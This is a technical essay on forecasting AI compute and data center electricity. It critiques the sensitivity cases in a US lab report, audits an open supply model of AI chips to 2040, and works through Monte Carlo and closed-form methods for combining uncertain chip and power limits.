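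The case with higher inference energy also leaves the power-limited stock unchanged, because idle power mainly matters when demand is low. Smith and colleagues therefore assume the same 148 gigawatts of grid connections as in the reference case.

A shorter service life reduces the number of servers more than it reduces computing capacity, because the oldest and least powerful servers retire first. Cutting the life from five years to four in the lifetime formula multiplies the stock by (1 − G⁻⁴) / (1 − G⁻⁵), where G is the yearly growth factor of shipments.

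| What the forecaster counts | Yearly growth in shipments | Loss when life falls from five years to four |
|---|---|---|
| Servers with accelerators | 1.2-fold | 13% |
| Computing capacity, if new servers improve 1.35-fold a year | 1.62-fold | 6% |
| Computing capacity, at the sales trend since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 2% |

The 1.2-fold rate is the average growth in server shipments in the reference case. The 1.35-fold improvement is Dean's estimate for chips with the same area of silicon. In the model, the number of AI servers falls from nearly 19 million to 16 million, a slightly larger drop than the formula predicts. Electricity use follows the number of servers fairly closely because Smith and colleagues assume that the power of most new AI servers hardly changes after 2026.

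The next table compares each case's effect on electricity with its approximate effect on compute. The compute figures are illustrative and use the 1.62-fold growth rate for the shorter life.

| Case | Electricity | Computing capacity | Work performed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer accelerators | −10.8% | −15% | −15% |
| More custom chips | +2.4% | Under +5% | Under +5% |
| Shorter life | −9.1% | −6% | −6% |
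| Higher inference energy | +20.6% | None | +25% |

Cutting accelerator shipments and shortening service life have similar effects on electricity use, but the cut in shipments removes more than twice as much computing capacity. Ranking inputs by their effect on electricity use would overstate how much service life and idle power affect computing capacity.

### Is 15% a wide enough range for shipments?

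Smith and colleagues obtained several successive IDC forecasts. In recent ones, the number of accelerators expected to ship in 2030 fell by as much as half, while forecast revenue rose between mid-2025 and December 2025. A 15% range looks narrow compared with these revisions. If shipments were half of the reference forecast, the model would give about 415 terawatt-hours, well below the combined low case.

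However, the number of chips can fall without any loss of computing capacity. If chipmakers replace 10 million two-die chips with 5 million four-die chips, the number of chips halves, but the total amount of silicon stays the same and the total power stays roughly the same. IDC told Smith and colleagues that it essentially forecasts future high-end GPUs as equivalents of Nvidia's B300, based on the number and size of their dies. This change in the unit explains some of the fall in IDC's forecasts, but Smith and colleagues don't estimate how much.

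IDC's spending forecasts have kept rising. In October, IDC (2025) stopped expecting US demand for accelerators to slow around the end of that year. The following February, Fernandez (2026) reported that IDC forecast more than $902 billion in AI infrastructure spending in 2029. By April, IDC (2026) expected more than $1 trillion. IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026), published in July, put the figure at $1.08 trillion, about 20% above the February forecast.

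Revenue can overstate growth in compute when prices rise. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter*, reported that GPU server revenue rose 28.1% from a year earlier, although GPU server shipments fell 10.8%. The average price rose 43.6%, which vendors attributed mainly to memory costs and component shortages. A shipment range in H100-equivalents would avoid the problems with both revenue and chip counts.

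The range for custom chips also looks narrow. Stolarski and colleagues found that revenue from servers with accelerators other than GPUs more than tripled in a year, to $27.5 billion. If custom chip shipments were double the reference forecast, electricity use would rise by about 100 terawatt-hours, compared with 15 in the case Smith and colleagues tested.

The reference case may also overstate how many custom chips go to the US. IDC had no regional breakdown for these chips, so Smith and colleagues assigned all shipments to the US. In the first quarter of 2026, IDC put the US share of AI infrastructure spending at 75.7%. If the US received the same share of custom chips, its electricity use would be about 25 terawatt-hours lower than in the reference case, but the world's compute would be the same.

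None of the cases has more GPUs than the reference case. By the model's arithmetic, 15% more GPUs would add about 55 terawatt-hours, so the combined high case is lower than it would have been if Smith and colleagues had varied GPU shipments in both directions.

### Fixed shipments and missing grid limits

Smith and colleagues keep yearly shipments the same when they shorten service life. They explain that buyers already account for expected lifetimes when they order chips. The four-year case therefore represents uncertainty about how long chips already last on average, not a change in the industry's behavior.

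This assumption is reasonable while chips are scarce. Replacing the 3 million missing servers would take about two-thirds of a year's shipments at the 2030 rate, and chipmakers couldn't easily produce that many extra. The assumption works less well for 2040. If chips failed sooner than buyers expected and factories had spare capacity, buyers would order replacements and the stock would shrink much less.

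The longest life in any of the cases is 5.5 years, although the fleets discussed earlier suggest a central estimate of about six. If shipments grow 1.2-fold a year, extending the life from five years to six would add 11% to the number of servers with accelerators and up to about 8% to total electricity use.

The model also assumes that every server has power as soon as it ships. Smith and colleagues left out limits on the grid, supply chains and regulation because they thought estimating these would require speculation beyond the available data. But IDC called power and grid capacity the main operational bottleneck for new data centers in major markets, and Stolarski and colleagues reported that power and cooling increasingly determine how quickly AI systems can be deployed.

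Delays in getting power could matter more than some of the inputs that Smith and colleagues tested. Electricity use in the reference case grows about 18% a year between 2028 and 2030, so delaying the whole expansion by one year would lower use in 2030 by about 15%. That is a bigger reduction than in either the fewer-accelerators case or the shorter-life case.

### What the combined bounds mean

Smith and colleagues call the range of 521 to 843 terawatt-hours a "stress test". They attach no probability to it and consider it unlikely that every input would reach its extreme at once. But they also call these figures the "ultimate estimate bounds" in their summary, so readers could easily mistake them for a forecast range. In *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, Marshall (2026) reported the range as a share, writing that data centers could use 9.5% to 15% of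 US electricity by 2030.

A case that combines extreme values for several inputs can be very unlikely. Suppose shipments, service life and training utilization each have a one-in-ten chance of being as low as the combined low case assumes. If the three are independent, the chance that all are that low is one in a thousand.

The inputs are probably correlated, though. Weak demand for AI would lower both shipments and utilization, so low values of both could easily occur together. A chip shortage would lower shipments but encourage owners to keep old chips longer, so the low case's combination of fewer chips and shorter lives is harder to justify.

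The 2024 report gave a single combined range for electricity use in 2028, 325 to 580 terawatt-hours. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory based its low and high chip shipments on two successive IDC forecasts, which implied between 8 and 12 million AI servers in operation by 2028. It also varied how hard the servers work, how much power they draw and how efficient cooling is. The range had no central estimate, and readers couldn't see how much each input contributed, so in 2026 Smith and colleagues added a reference case and tested inputs separately. Their reference case has 464 terawatt-hours in 2028, close to the middle of the earlier range.

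The 2026 report also changes how the model handles a cut in accelerator shipments. The 2024 report held the total number of servers constant, so conventional servers replaced any missing AI servers and offset part of the fall in electricity use. In the 2026 report, a cut leaves the number of conventional servers unchanged.

Smith and colleagues stopped varying two of the 2024 report's inputs, busy-server power and PUE, because they now considered the data on them reliable. Varying PUE by 10% in either direction, as the 2024 report did, would change the 2030 total by about 65 terawatt-hours, slightly more than the four-year life does. Varying the power of a busy server between 60% and 80% of its rating, as that report also did, would change the total by about 7% in either direction. Assumed inference utilization fell from 40% to 20% between the two reports. Returning it to 40% would add about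 16% to the 2030 total, but Smith and colleagues tested values only up to 30%.

The time horizon also limits what the cases can show. Smith, the 2026 report's lead author, told a conference in January 2025 that forecasts three to four years ahead can draw on chip orders and data centers under construction, but called longer forecasts "much more speculative" (Smith, 2025, slides on the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*).

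A set of scenarios can all miss the outcome, as Berkeley Lab's earlier ones did. Its 2016 report projected that US data center electricity use would stay flat through 2020 if trends continued, or fall if efficiency improved faster. The 2024 report estimated that use from 2018 to 2020 had been higher than in any of those scenarios. The scenarios hadn't included the rise of AI, so combining the most extreme values of their inputs would not have accounted for it.

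## An open model of AI compute to 2040

*AI Economy Timelines*, an open project from May 2026, is one of the few published models that combine chip shipments, retirement, power and capital in one calculation that runs to 2040. Its findings memo lists an "automated analysis pipeline" as the author, and its results deserve no weight as a forecast. The project is still worth auditing because it publishes its equations, inputs and sensitivity results, and because any model of this kind could contain the same mistakes.

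### How the model works

The project's supply component is the *Supply Capacity Model*. According to *Component Contracts*, which documents each part of the project, the model follows these steps for every year from 2024 to 2040:

1. It draws straight lines between the input values for 2024, 2025, 2026, 2030 and 2040.
2. It adds shipments to the stock and subtracts retirements, which gives the chip-limited stock.
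3. It separately calculates the stocks that power, data center space and capital would allow.
4. It takes the lowest of the four and records which limit it was.
5. It multiplies that stock by the H100's 16-bit speed, the seconds in a year and utilization.

The power and data center limits share most of their formula:

power-limited stock = AI data center power × share used for AI / power per H100-equivalent

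data-center-limited stock = AI data center power × packing efficiency / power per H100-equivalent

Packing efficiency is the fraction of a site's power capacity that can host accelerators, given its cooling, space, transformers and permits. In the base case, the share used for AI is 0.85 and packing efficiency is 1, so the data center limit is always 18% above the power limit. It can never bind, so the base case effectively has only three limits.

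*Input Provenance*, the project's assumption register, gives a source and a confidence rating for each input. About 25% of the ratings are high, 55% medium and 20% low, and most of the low ones are for 2040. These are some of the base-case inputs:

| Input | 2024 | Later value | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator power per H100-equivalent | 0.7 kW | 0.25 kW in 2030 | Nvidia datasheet, then Epoch AI |
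| Server overhead × PUE | 1.5 × about 1.2 | 1.5 × 1.1 | Typical industry figures |
| AI data center power | 12 GW | 80 GW in 2030, 300 GW in 2040 | IEA, Epoch AI and the pipeline's own estimates |
| Accelerator cost per H100-equivalent | $30,000 | $15,000 in 2030 | Nvidia, then the pipeline's own estimates |
| Yearly AI capital spending | $210 billion | $1.5 trillion in 2030, $3 trillion in 2040 | Company filings |
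| Utilization | 40% | 55% in 2040 | Published figures for training runs |
| Service life | 5 years | 5 years | Depreciation schedules in company filings |

The last row uses accounting life as service life, although five years is at least close to what the fleet evidence supports.

### Four scenarios

| Scenario | Usable compute in 2040 (FLOP) | Average yearly growth | Stock in 2040 (millions of H100-equivalents) | Binding limit |
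|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.65 × 10³¹ | 46% | 959 | Capital to 2036, then chips |
| Capital-rich | 2.89 × 10³¹ | 50% | 1,680 | Chips to 2027, capital to 2034, then chips |
| Chip-constrained | 6.54 × 10³⁰ | 38% | 349 | Capital to 2026, then chips |
| Power and data center constrained | 6.64 × 10³⁰ | 39% | 387 | Capital to 2026, then data centers |

Growth slows sharply over the forecast period, which the average rates don't show. The base-case stock grows 2.7-fold in 2025 but only about 17% a year between 2035 and 2040.

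The chip-constrained scenario also differs from the base case in utilization and chip life. Dividing compute by stock shows that it assumes 60% utilization in 2040, compared with 55% in the base case, and its chips last six years instead of five. Owners might well use scarce chips harder and keep them longer, but these changes offset part of the shortage the scenario is meant to measure. Without them, its 2040 compute would be about 17% lower.

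In the power and data center scenario, packing efficiency falls to 0.65 by 2040 while the share used for AI is 0.80, so the data center limit is lower than the power limit. The memo concludes that power does not bind in any scenario, but in this one the power limit is only 23% above the data center limit in 2040. Both limits use the same gigawatt figure, so the assumed packing efficiency determines which one binds in the model.

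Several statements in the documentation conflict with its own numbers:

- The memo describes chip-constrained compute in 2040 as about 25% of the base case, but its table gives 40%.
- It puts base-case capital spending at about $22 trillion through 2040, but the yearly figures add up to about $29 trillion.
- *Model Walkthrough* has data centers binding from 2026 in the power and data center scenario, a year earlier than the memo does.

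The project's automated check passed on all 53 items. According to *Model State* (2026), the check tests whether each promised file exists and isn't empty, so it wouldn't catch errors like these.

The binding limit also changes with the inputs. A first draft of the *Supply Capacity Model*, with the same date as the final memo, used round-number placeholders for nearly every input. In that draft, chips were the binding limit in 2030, and base-case compute reached 1.01 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2040. After the pipeline replaced the placeholders with sourced figures, capital became the binding limit in 2030, and base-case compute in 2040 rose by 63%.

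### What the one-at-a-time tests show

The pipeline varied three inputs one at a time, multiplying each by factors between 0.5 and 2 in every year. The table compares the pipeline's published results for 2040 with what the model's documented equations should give. Both columns show usable compute as a multiple of the base case.

| Change | Published result | From the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments halved | 0.55 | 0.50 |
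| Shipments doubled | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Capital halved | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Capital doubled | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Data center power halved | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Data center power doubled | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The values in the right-hand column are derived from two published results. Chips are the binding limit in 2040, so the chip limit equals the base-case stock. Doubling shipments raises compute only 1.5-fold because capital then becomes the binding limit, so the capital limit is 1.5 times the base-case stock. Halving power lowers compute to 0.85 times the base-case stock, so the full power limit is 1.7 times that stock.

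The published results for shipments and capital can't both follow from these equations. Chips are the binding limit in 2040, so doubling capital should have no effect, but the published table shows a 40% gain. The code may link capital and shipments in a way the documentation leaves out, or the table may be wrong. Anyone who wants to use these multipliers should rerun the code first.

Even a correct version of the table would be a poor guide to which inputs matter. Doubling power alone has no effect because power is slack, meaning its limit is above the binding one. The next table uses the limits above to show the effect of doubling several inputs together.

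| Inputs doubled | Stock in 2040 (millions of H100-equivalents) | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 959 | Chips |
| Shipments | about 1,440 | Capital |
| Shipments and capital | about 1,630 | Power |
| Shipments, capital and power | about 1,920 | Chips |

Doubling power adds nothing by itself, but it adds 18% once shipments and capital have doubled. A test that varies one input at a time can't detect this, because it holds the other inputs at their base-case values. Shipments and capital are also likely to rise together, since chipmakers expand when buyers have money. *Component Contracts* describes such correlations as the likely main difficulty for the project's planned Monte Carlo component.

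Özgün, McConnell and colleagues had the same problem in *Feeding the Machine*, which models data centers to 2060. Their model limits construction to the lower of what grid power and chip supply allow. Grid power didn't limit construction in their base run, so they cut its availability to 50% and then 25%. The effects appeared in the 2030s, and the power capacity of AI data centers fell in proportion to the cut. Tightening a limit until it changes the forecast shows how much room the forecast has, which is more useful than reporting that the limit has no effect.

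### Inputs the tests leave out

*Executive Summary* describes shipments, data center capacity and capital as the three inputs that affect the forecast most. The pipeline's published results include no tests of the other twelve inputs, so they give no basis for that ranking. Service life, utilization and chip efficiency can each change the 2040 result as much as halving data center power does.

**Service life.** The memo claims that extending chip life from five years to six reduces the shipments needed to maintain the same stock by about 17%. That is correct only if the stock isn't growing, when owners replace one-sixth of it each year instead of one-fifth. In a growing fleet, most shipments go toward expansion. The lifetime formula from earlier gives the saving, with G as the yearly growth factor:

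saving = 1 − (1 − G⁻⁵) / (1 − G⁻⁶)

| Yearly growth | Shipments saved by a sixth year of life |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| 17%, the stock's growth in 2035–2040 | 11% |
| 46%, average growth in usable compute | 5% |

If shipments stay the same, extending the service life from five years to six increases the 2040 stock by up to about 12%, and shortening it to four reduces the stock by about 14%. That reduction is almost as large as the published effect of halving data center power. Neither change would affect the total before 2037, because capital is the binding limit until then.

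The model's capital limit also leaves out retirement. It counts all spending since 2024, including spending on chips that have since retired. Only about $13.5 trillion of the $29 trillion falls in the last five years, the assumed life of a chip. Counting only that spending would cut the capital limit by more than half, and capital could then still be the binding limit in 2040.

**Utilization.** Usable compute is proportional to utilization, so if utilization stayed at 40% instead of rising to 55%, the 2040 total would be 27% lower. At 32%, the earlier example's average after allowing for idle time, the total would be 42% lower. *Project Scope*, the plan for the model, called for a table of results at different utilization rates, but the final memo doesn't list one among its outputs.

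The 40% and 55% come from figures for training runs, but the model applies them to every chip in the world. They also don't fit the published results for the middle years. Dividing compute by stock gives 40% in 2024 and 55% in 2040, but about 37% in 2030 and 2035. The stock figures for the middle years probably include chips that the capital limit rules out.

**Chip efficiency.** The base case has 300 gigawatts for 959 million H100-equivalents in 2040, or 313 watts each, including overhead. An H100 needs 1,750 watts at the higher of Epoch AI's two overhead factors, so the average running chip must do 5.6 times as much computation per watt as an H100. If efficiency improves only fourfold, each H100-equivalent will need about 438 watts. The 300 gigawatts will then run only 686 million, and power will limit the stock to 28% below the base case.

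Better chips account for a factor of four in Epoch AI's 24-fold power saving. The register cites the full 24-fold saving for its figure of 0.25 kilowatts in 2030, but a fall from 0.7 to 0.25 kilowatts is only a 2.8-fold improvement. The figure is more conservative than its source, and the citation does not support it. If efficiency stopped improving in 2030, the register's figures would imply a power limit of about 620 million H100-equivalents in 2040. The conclusion that power does not limit compute therefore depends on progress after 2030, the period with most of the low-confidence inputs.

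Power may still not limit AI compute. A 5.6-fold efficiency gain over 16 years requires chips to improve by only about 11% a year, well below the 28–40% they have achieved. Doubling the gigawatts in the model would not have shown that the result depends on this rate.

### The inputs against the record

The model was already out of date when the pipeline generated its memo in May 2026. It has 8.6 million H100-equivalents for 2025, but Epoch AI had published a count of more than 15 million sold on January 8, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

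| Quantity | Model's base case | Record or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stock, end of 2024 | 3.2 million | 6.9 million sold |
| Stock, end of 2025 | 8.6 million | about 20 million sold, of which 12–16 million running |
| Stock, end of 2026 | 18 million | about 49 million sold, if the recent trend holds |
| AI power, 2025 | 22 GW | about 30 GW to run every chip sold |
| AI capital spending, 2026 | $500 billion | approaching a rate of $1 trillion a year |

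The difference between the model's 16-bit unit and Epoch AI's 8-bit one explains little of the gap. Epoch AI's ranges usually have a margin of a factor of 1.5. If its whole 2025 total were too high by that much, the corrected total would be 13 million, still 50% more than the model's figure.

Part of the error comes from treating a forecast for one training run as the world total. The register anchors the base case to Epoch AI's forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run in 2030. That forecast implied a world stock of around 500 million, but the model's world stock reaches only 118 million that year.

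The chip-constrained scenario is based on the low end of the same forecast, 20 million H100-equivalents, which is about what the world had bought by the end of 2025. The scenario's compute for 2030 implies a running stock of roughly 45 million. If sales keep to their recent trend, the total sold will pass that by the end of 2026, so the scenario is no longer a plausible lower bound.

The capital limit starts too low because it relies mainly on filings from four cloud companies and on the Stargate data center project. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest cloud companies, including those four, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which leaves about 29% with other buyers.

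The model also overstates the cost of computing capacity. It starts with a chip price of $30,000 per H100-equivalent and multiplies this by 2.2 to cover servers, networking and buildings, for a total of $66,000. At that price, the roughly 13 million H100-equivalents sold in 2025 would have cost about $860 billion, more than twice the total capital investment of the five largest US technology firms that year. The model expects the chip price to fall to $15,000 by 2030, but buyers were already paying $13,000 to $17,000 per H100-equivalent in early 2025, based on the price range that You and colleagues used for the B200.

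These errors affect both the total and which limit binds. With the register's 2024 figures for chip power and overhead, 22 gigawatts would run about 15 million H100-equivalents. That is far more than the model's 8.6 million but fewer than the 20 million sold, so power did not appear to be the limit in 2025 partly because the model's stock of chips was too small.

The same could be true of 2040. As a crude illustration, scaling up the base-case stock by the ratio of 20 million to 8.6 million gives about 2.2 billion H100-equivalents in 2040, well above the model's power limit of 1.6 billion. But scaling up power by the ratio of 30 to 22 gigawatts raises that limit to about 2.2 billion as well. With both corrections, it's unclear from the model whether chips or power would be the binding limit in 2040.

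The project's estimates for single training runs fit the record no better. It estimates that the largest run of 2024 used 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run. It forecasts that the largest run of 2040 will use 6.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about a third of what Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030.

### Other long-range models

Most other models that reach 2035 or later address different questions. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) adds AI computing to an established model of energy and the economy and runs it for the US to 2050. In the model, demand depends on income and prices, and nothing limits the supply of chips or capital. In the baseline, AI data centers use about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 830 in 2050.

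They found that the response to prices changed projected electricity use by no more than 5%. The response to income mattered far more. In the baseline, a 1% rise in income raises demand for AI computing by 2.5%. Raising that figure to 3.5% increased projected electricity use at mid-century by about 150%.

The same forecast of better chip efficiency can lower one model's projection and raise the other's. Kim and colleagues start from the demand for computing, so better efficiency reduces projected electricity use. The *Supply Capacity Model* starts from the gigawatts available, so better efficiency lets more chips run when power is the binding limit.

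The two models also project very different growth. Kim and colleagues' baseline holds energy per calculation fixed, so US AI computing only doubles between 2030 and 2050. In the *Supply Capacity Model*, world compute grows 12-fold between 2030 and 2040. The two models' FLOP totals aren't comparable, because Kim and colleagues assume about 13 billion FLOP per joule, roughly a twentieth of what an H100 delivers at 40% utilization, including facility overhead.

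In Özgün and colleagues' model, demand influences supply. Rising electricity use prompts investment in the grid after a delay, and demand for computing leads chipmakers to expand. In *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, a planner chooses how much to invest in AI based on expected returns, and rapid expansion carries extra costs. The *Supply Capacity Model* instead uses a fixed input of $3 trillion for capital in 2040, so investment doesn't rise during a chip shortage or fall during a glut.

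Shorter forecasts differ from the *Supply Capacity Model* on whether capital is the main constraint. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* examined financing, hardware and power through 2030. Its fastest scenario requires $2.35 trillion of capital and adds 84 gigawatts of demand to the US grid. CSIS concluded that US capital markets could probably provide the financing, whereas capital is the binding limit in the model until 2036.

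National projections can show much slower growth. The UK government cites a McKinsey high-demand scenario in which the power used by the UK's AI computing equipment grows about 7.5-fold, from 1.8 gigawatts in 2024 to 13.6 gigawatts in 2035. Worldwide AI power in the *Supply Capacity Model* grows about 16-fold over the same period.

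## Carrying uncertainty ranges through a supply model

The *Supply Capacity Model* gives a single figure for the 2040 compute stock in each scenario, although most of its low-confidence guesses are inputs for that year. A Monte Carlo simulation, which You and colleagues used for chip sales, would replace those guesses with ranges and produce a range for the stock. Recording which limit binds in each run would also give the probability that chips, power or money will hold compute back. A model with only two limits, chips and power, can illustrate the method.

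### An illustrative model for 2040

The inputs are illustrative. Stocks are in billions of H100-equivalents.

| Quantity in 2040 | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-limited stock | 1 | 0.1–10 |
| Power available for AI | 184 GW | 92–368 GW |
| Yearly gain in compute per watt, 2026–2040 | 19.6% | 10–30% |
| Power-limited stock, from the two rows above | 1.5 | 0.39–5.8 |

The average H100-equivalent needs about 1.5 kilowatts in 2026. If compute per watt improves by 19.6% a year for 14 years, it will be 12 times higher by 2040, and each H100-equivalent will need about 0.12 kilowatts. 184 gigawatts would then run 1.5 billion H100-equivalents. The range for efficiency gains is mostly below the 28–40% a year measured in the past, because progress may slow.

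The chip-limited stock would reach 1 billion H100-equivalents in 2040 if makers shipped 29 million in 2026, shipments then grew 16% a year and chips lasted six years. It would be about 0.1 billion if shipments fell 5% a year, and about 10 billion if they grew 40% a year. The median of 1 billion is probably too low for a real forecast, since Epoch AI's 2024 report implied a world stock of about 500 million by 2030.

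### Turning ranges into distributions

A simulation needs a probability for every value in a range. The lognormal distribution is a common choice for quantities that can't be negative and could be wrong by a large factor. The logarithm of such a quantity follows a bell curve, so a value ten times the median is as likely as one a tenth of it. A 90% range covers 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the median, which gives:

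standard deviation of the logarithm = ln(top of range / bottom of range) / 3.29

For the chip-limited stock, this is ln(100) / 3.29 = 1.40.

The power-limited stock combines two uncertain inputs. Gigawatts are uncertain by a factor of two either way, which gives a standard deviation of 0.42. Efficiency gains of 10% and 30% a year multiply compute per watt by 3.8 and 39 over 14 years, which gives 0.71. If the two inputs are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add up:

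√(0.42² + 0.71²) = 0.83

The 90% range for the power-limited stock extends by a factor of 3.9 above and below the central estimate. Multiplying the ends of the two input ranges would give a factor of 6.4, which is too wide because both inputs rarely reach their extremes together. Chip efficiency accounts for 74% of the variance in the power-limited stock, so better evidence about efficiency would narrow this range more than better evidence about gigawatts.

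Some ranges are lopsided, and a lognormal distribution fits them badly. Epoch AI's 2024 model of training runs used metalog distributions, flexible curves that can fit any reasonable guesses for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

### Drawing the inputs together

Each run of the simulation has five steps:

1. Draw one value for each input: shipment growth, service life, gigawatts and efficiency gain.
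2. Run the stock equation year by year from 2026 to 2040 to get the chip-limited stock.
3. Divide the gigawatts by the power per H100-equivalent to get the power-limited stock.
4. Take the lower of the two stocks.
5. Record that stock and which limit bound.

JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), an international guide to measurement uncertainty, covers the same method for models with any number of inputs and one output. Three possible draws look like this:

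| Shipment growth | Service life | AI power | Efficiency gain | Chip-limited stock | Power-limited stock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5 years | 150 GW | 22% | 0.37 | 1.62 | 0.37 (chips) |
| 20% | 6 years | 250 GW | 12% | 1.49 | 0.81 | 0.81 (power) |
| 30% | 7 years | 200 GW | 20% | 4.16 | 1.71 | 1.71 (power) |

Each growth rate stays the same for all 14 years of a run. Drawing a new rate every year would give a much narrower range, because high and low years would cancel out. With yearly growth between −5% and 40%, 2040 shipments are uncertain by a factor of 15 either way if each run uses a single rate, but by a factor of only about two if each year's rate is drawn independently. A single rate is better when the uncertainty is about the long-run trend. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a forecast of the hardware and energy that AI video generation will need, likewise draws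 one coherent sample for each input in each of its 10,000 runs.

### How often each limit binds

Suppose chip supply turns out to be 1% higher in every draw. In the draws where chips bind, the result rises by 1%. In the draws where power binds, the result stays the same. If chips bind in 60% of draws, the average rise is therefore 0.6%. A few draws are so close to a tie that power takes over partway through the increase, but they become negligible as the increase gets smaller. In general:

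effect of a small proportional change in a limit = change × probability that the limit binds

This holds for any distributions and any correlation between the limits, as long as exact ties have no probability.

With lognormal limits, the forecaster can calculate the probability without a simulation. Chips bind when the chip-limited stock is below the power-limited stock. The gap between the two logarithms has a mean of ln(1.5) − ln(1) = 0.405. If the limits are independent, its standard deviation is:

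a = √(1.40² + 0.83²) = 1.63

The mean is 0.405 / 1.63 = 0.25 standard deviations above zero, so the normal variable is positive about 60% of the time. Chips are therefore the binding limit with a probability of about 60%, and power with a probability of about 40%. A 1% increase in the chip limit raises the typical result by about 0.6%, compared with about 0.4% for the same increase in the power limit.

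The same relationship appears in other fields. *Identities for maximum, minimum, and maxmin random utility models* (De Palma and Kilani, 2017) links the expected value of the worst option to the probability that each option is the worst. *Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form* (Kučera and Zimmermann, 2026) uses the version for a maximum to plan robot paths over rough ground. A wheel rests on the highest point beneath it, so a small increase in one point's height raises the wheel's expected height in proportion to the chance that the wheel rests on that point.

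### Clark's formula and the typical result

With both inputs at their medians, the model gives 1 billion H100-equivalents, the lower of 1 and 1.5 billion. The typical result across all draws is lower because limited power often keeps some chips from running in draws with plenty of chips, while extra power can't make up for a shortage of chips in other draws.

In *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, Clark (1961) published formulas for the maximum of two normal variables, including correlated ones. Nadarajah and Kotz (2008), in *Exact Distribution of the Max/Min of Two Gaussian Random Variables*, also give the version for a minimum. Applied to the logarithms of the two limits, it is:

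average ln(result) = ln(C) × p + ln(P) × (1 − p) − a × φ(d)

- C and P are the median chip-limited and power-limited stocks.
- p is the probability that chips bind.
- a is the standard deviation of the gap between the logarithms.
- d is the mean gap divided by a, and φ(d) is the height of the standard bell curve at d.

With stocks in billions, the illustrative values give:

0 × 0.60 + 0.405 × 0.40 − 1.63 × 0.387 = −0.466

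Converting back from logarithms gives e^−0.466 = 0.63 billion. This is the geometric mean of the results, the "typical result" here, and it is 37% below the 1 billion obtained from the medians.

The geometric mean also differs slightly from the median result of 0.69 billion. The two would be equal if the result were lognormal, but the minimum of two lognormal variables isn't lognormal. Nadarajah and Kotz found that treating the maximum of two normal variables as normal works very poorly when their standard deviations differ, as they do here. A lognormal curve with the right mean and variance would put the 90% range at 0.12 to 3.4 billion, while the exact range is 0.10 to 2.8 billion. Clark's formula is therefore useful for checking a simulation's average, but the forecaster should take the range from the simulated draws.

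The power limit lowers the top of the range from 10 billion to 2.8 billion but barely changes the bottom, because power rarely limits compute when chips are very scarce.

Adding more limits reduces the result further. Clark could only approximate the case of three or more variables. The usual method, which Kučera and Zimmermann also use, combines two variables, treats the combination as normally distributed and then adds the next variable. If money imposed a third limit, independent of the others and with the same distribution as the power limit, the typical result would fall to about 0.5 billion.

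### When chips and power rise together

The calculation so far treats the two limits as independent, but strong demand for AI would bring investment in both chip factories and power plants. For this reason, Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in US data center power and growth in GPU production.

To give the chip and power limits a correlation of 0.7, the forecaster draws two independent numbers, z and w, from a standard normal distribution. The forecaster then uses z to set the chip limit and 0.7z + 0.71w to set the power limit. A Gaussian copula extends this approach to inputs that are not normally or lognormally distributed, and Epoch AI used one for its 2024 model.

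In the calculation of the typical result, correlation changes only the spread of the gap between the limits:

a² = 1.40² + 0.83² − 2 × correlation × 1.40 × 0.83

A correlation of 0.7 lowers a from 1.63 to 1.01. The table compares the results, with stocks in billions of H100-equivalents.

| | Independent limits | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical result (geometric mean) | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Median result | 0.69 | 0.87 |
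| 90% range | 0.10–2.8 | 0.10–4.7 |
| Probability that chips bind | 60% | 66% |
| Probability that power binds | 40% | 34% |

Correlation raises the typical result because draws with many chips usually also have the power to run them. It also raises the top of the range by about two-thirds, so a forecaster who assumes independence will be too confident that compute stays below 3 billion. At a correlation of 0.5, the typical result is 0.73 billion. Even perfect correlation gives only 0.92 billion, because the chip limit varies more than the power limit and each is still the lower of the two in some draws.

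Some inputs may move in opposite directions. If electricity is scarce, buyers will pay more for efficient chips, so fewer gigawatts could coincide with larger efficiency gains. A correlation of −0.5 between gigawatts and efficiency gains would narrow the range for the power-limited stock from a factor of 3.9 either way to a factor of 2.8.

Forecasters can rarely estimate such correlations reliably from data, because there is only one history of AI investment. They can instead run the model with two or three plausible values for each correlation and report how much the result changes.

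### What share of the spread each input causes

The probability that a limit binds measures the effect of a small change in that limit. How much the limit adds to the uncertainty also depends on the width of its range, so a limit that often binds adds little if forecasters already know it well.

Variance shares measure each input's contribution to the uncertainty. Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, defines two kinds for models with independent inputs. The first-order share is the fraction of the result's variance that an input causes on its own:

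first-order share = variance of the average result at each value of the input / total variance

The total share also includes interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another:

total share = average variance that remains when every other input is fixed / total variance

An input's total share is never smaller than its first-order share. As *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) explains, the difference measures how much the input matters through interactions with other inputs.

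For the illustrative model with independent limits, the shares of the variance in the logarithm of the result are:

| Input | First-order share | Total share | Probability that it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-limited stock | 79% | 88% | 60% |
| Power-limited stock | 12% | 21% | 40% |

On average, learning the true chip limit would reduce the variance by 79%, and learning the true power limit would reduce it by only 12%. These first-order shares add up to about 90%, and the interaction between the two limits accounts for the rest. The chip limit causes far more of the uncertainty than you would expect from its 60% chance of binding, because its range is much wider.

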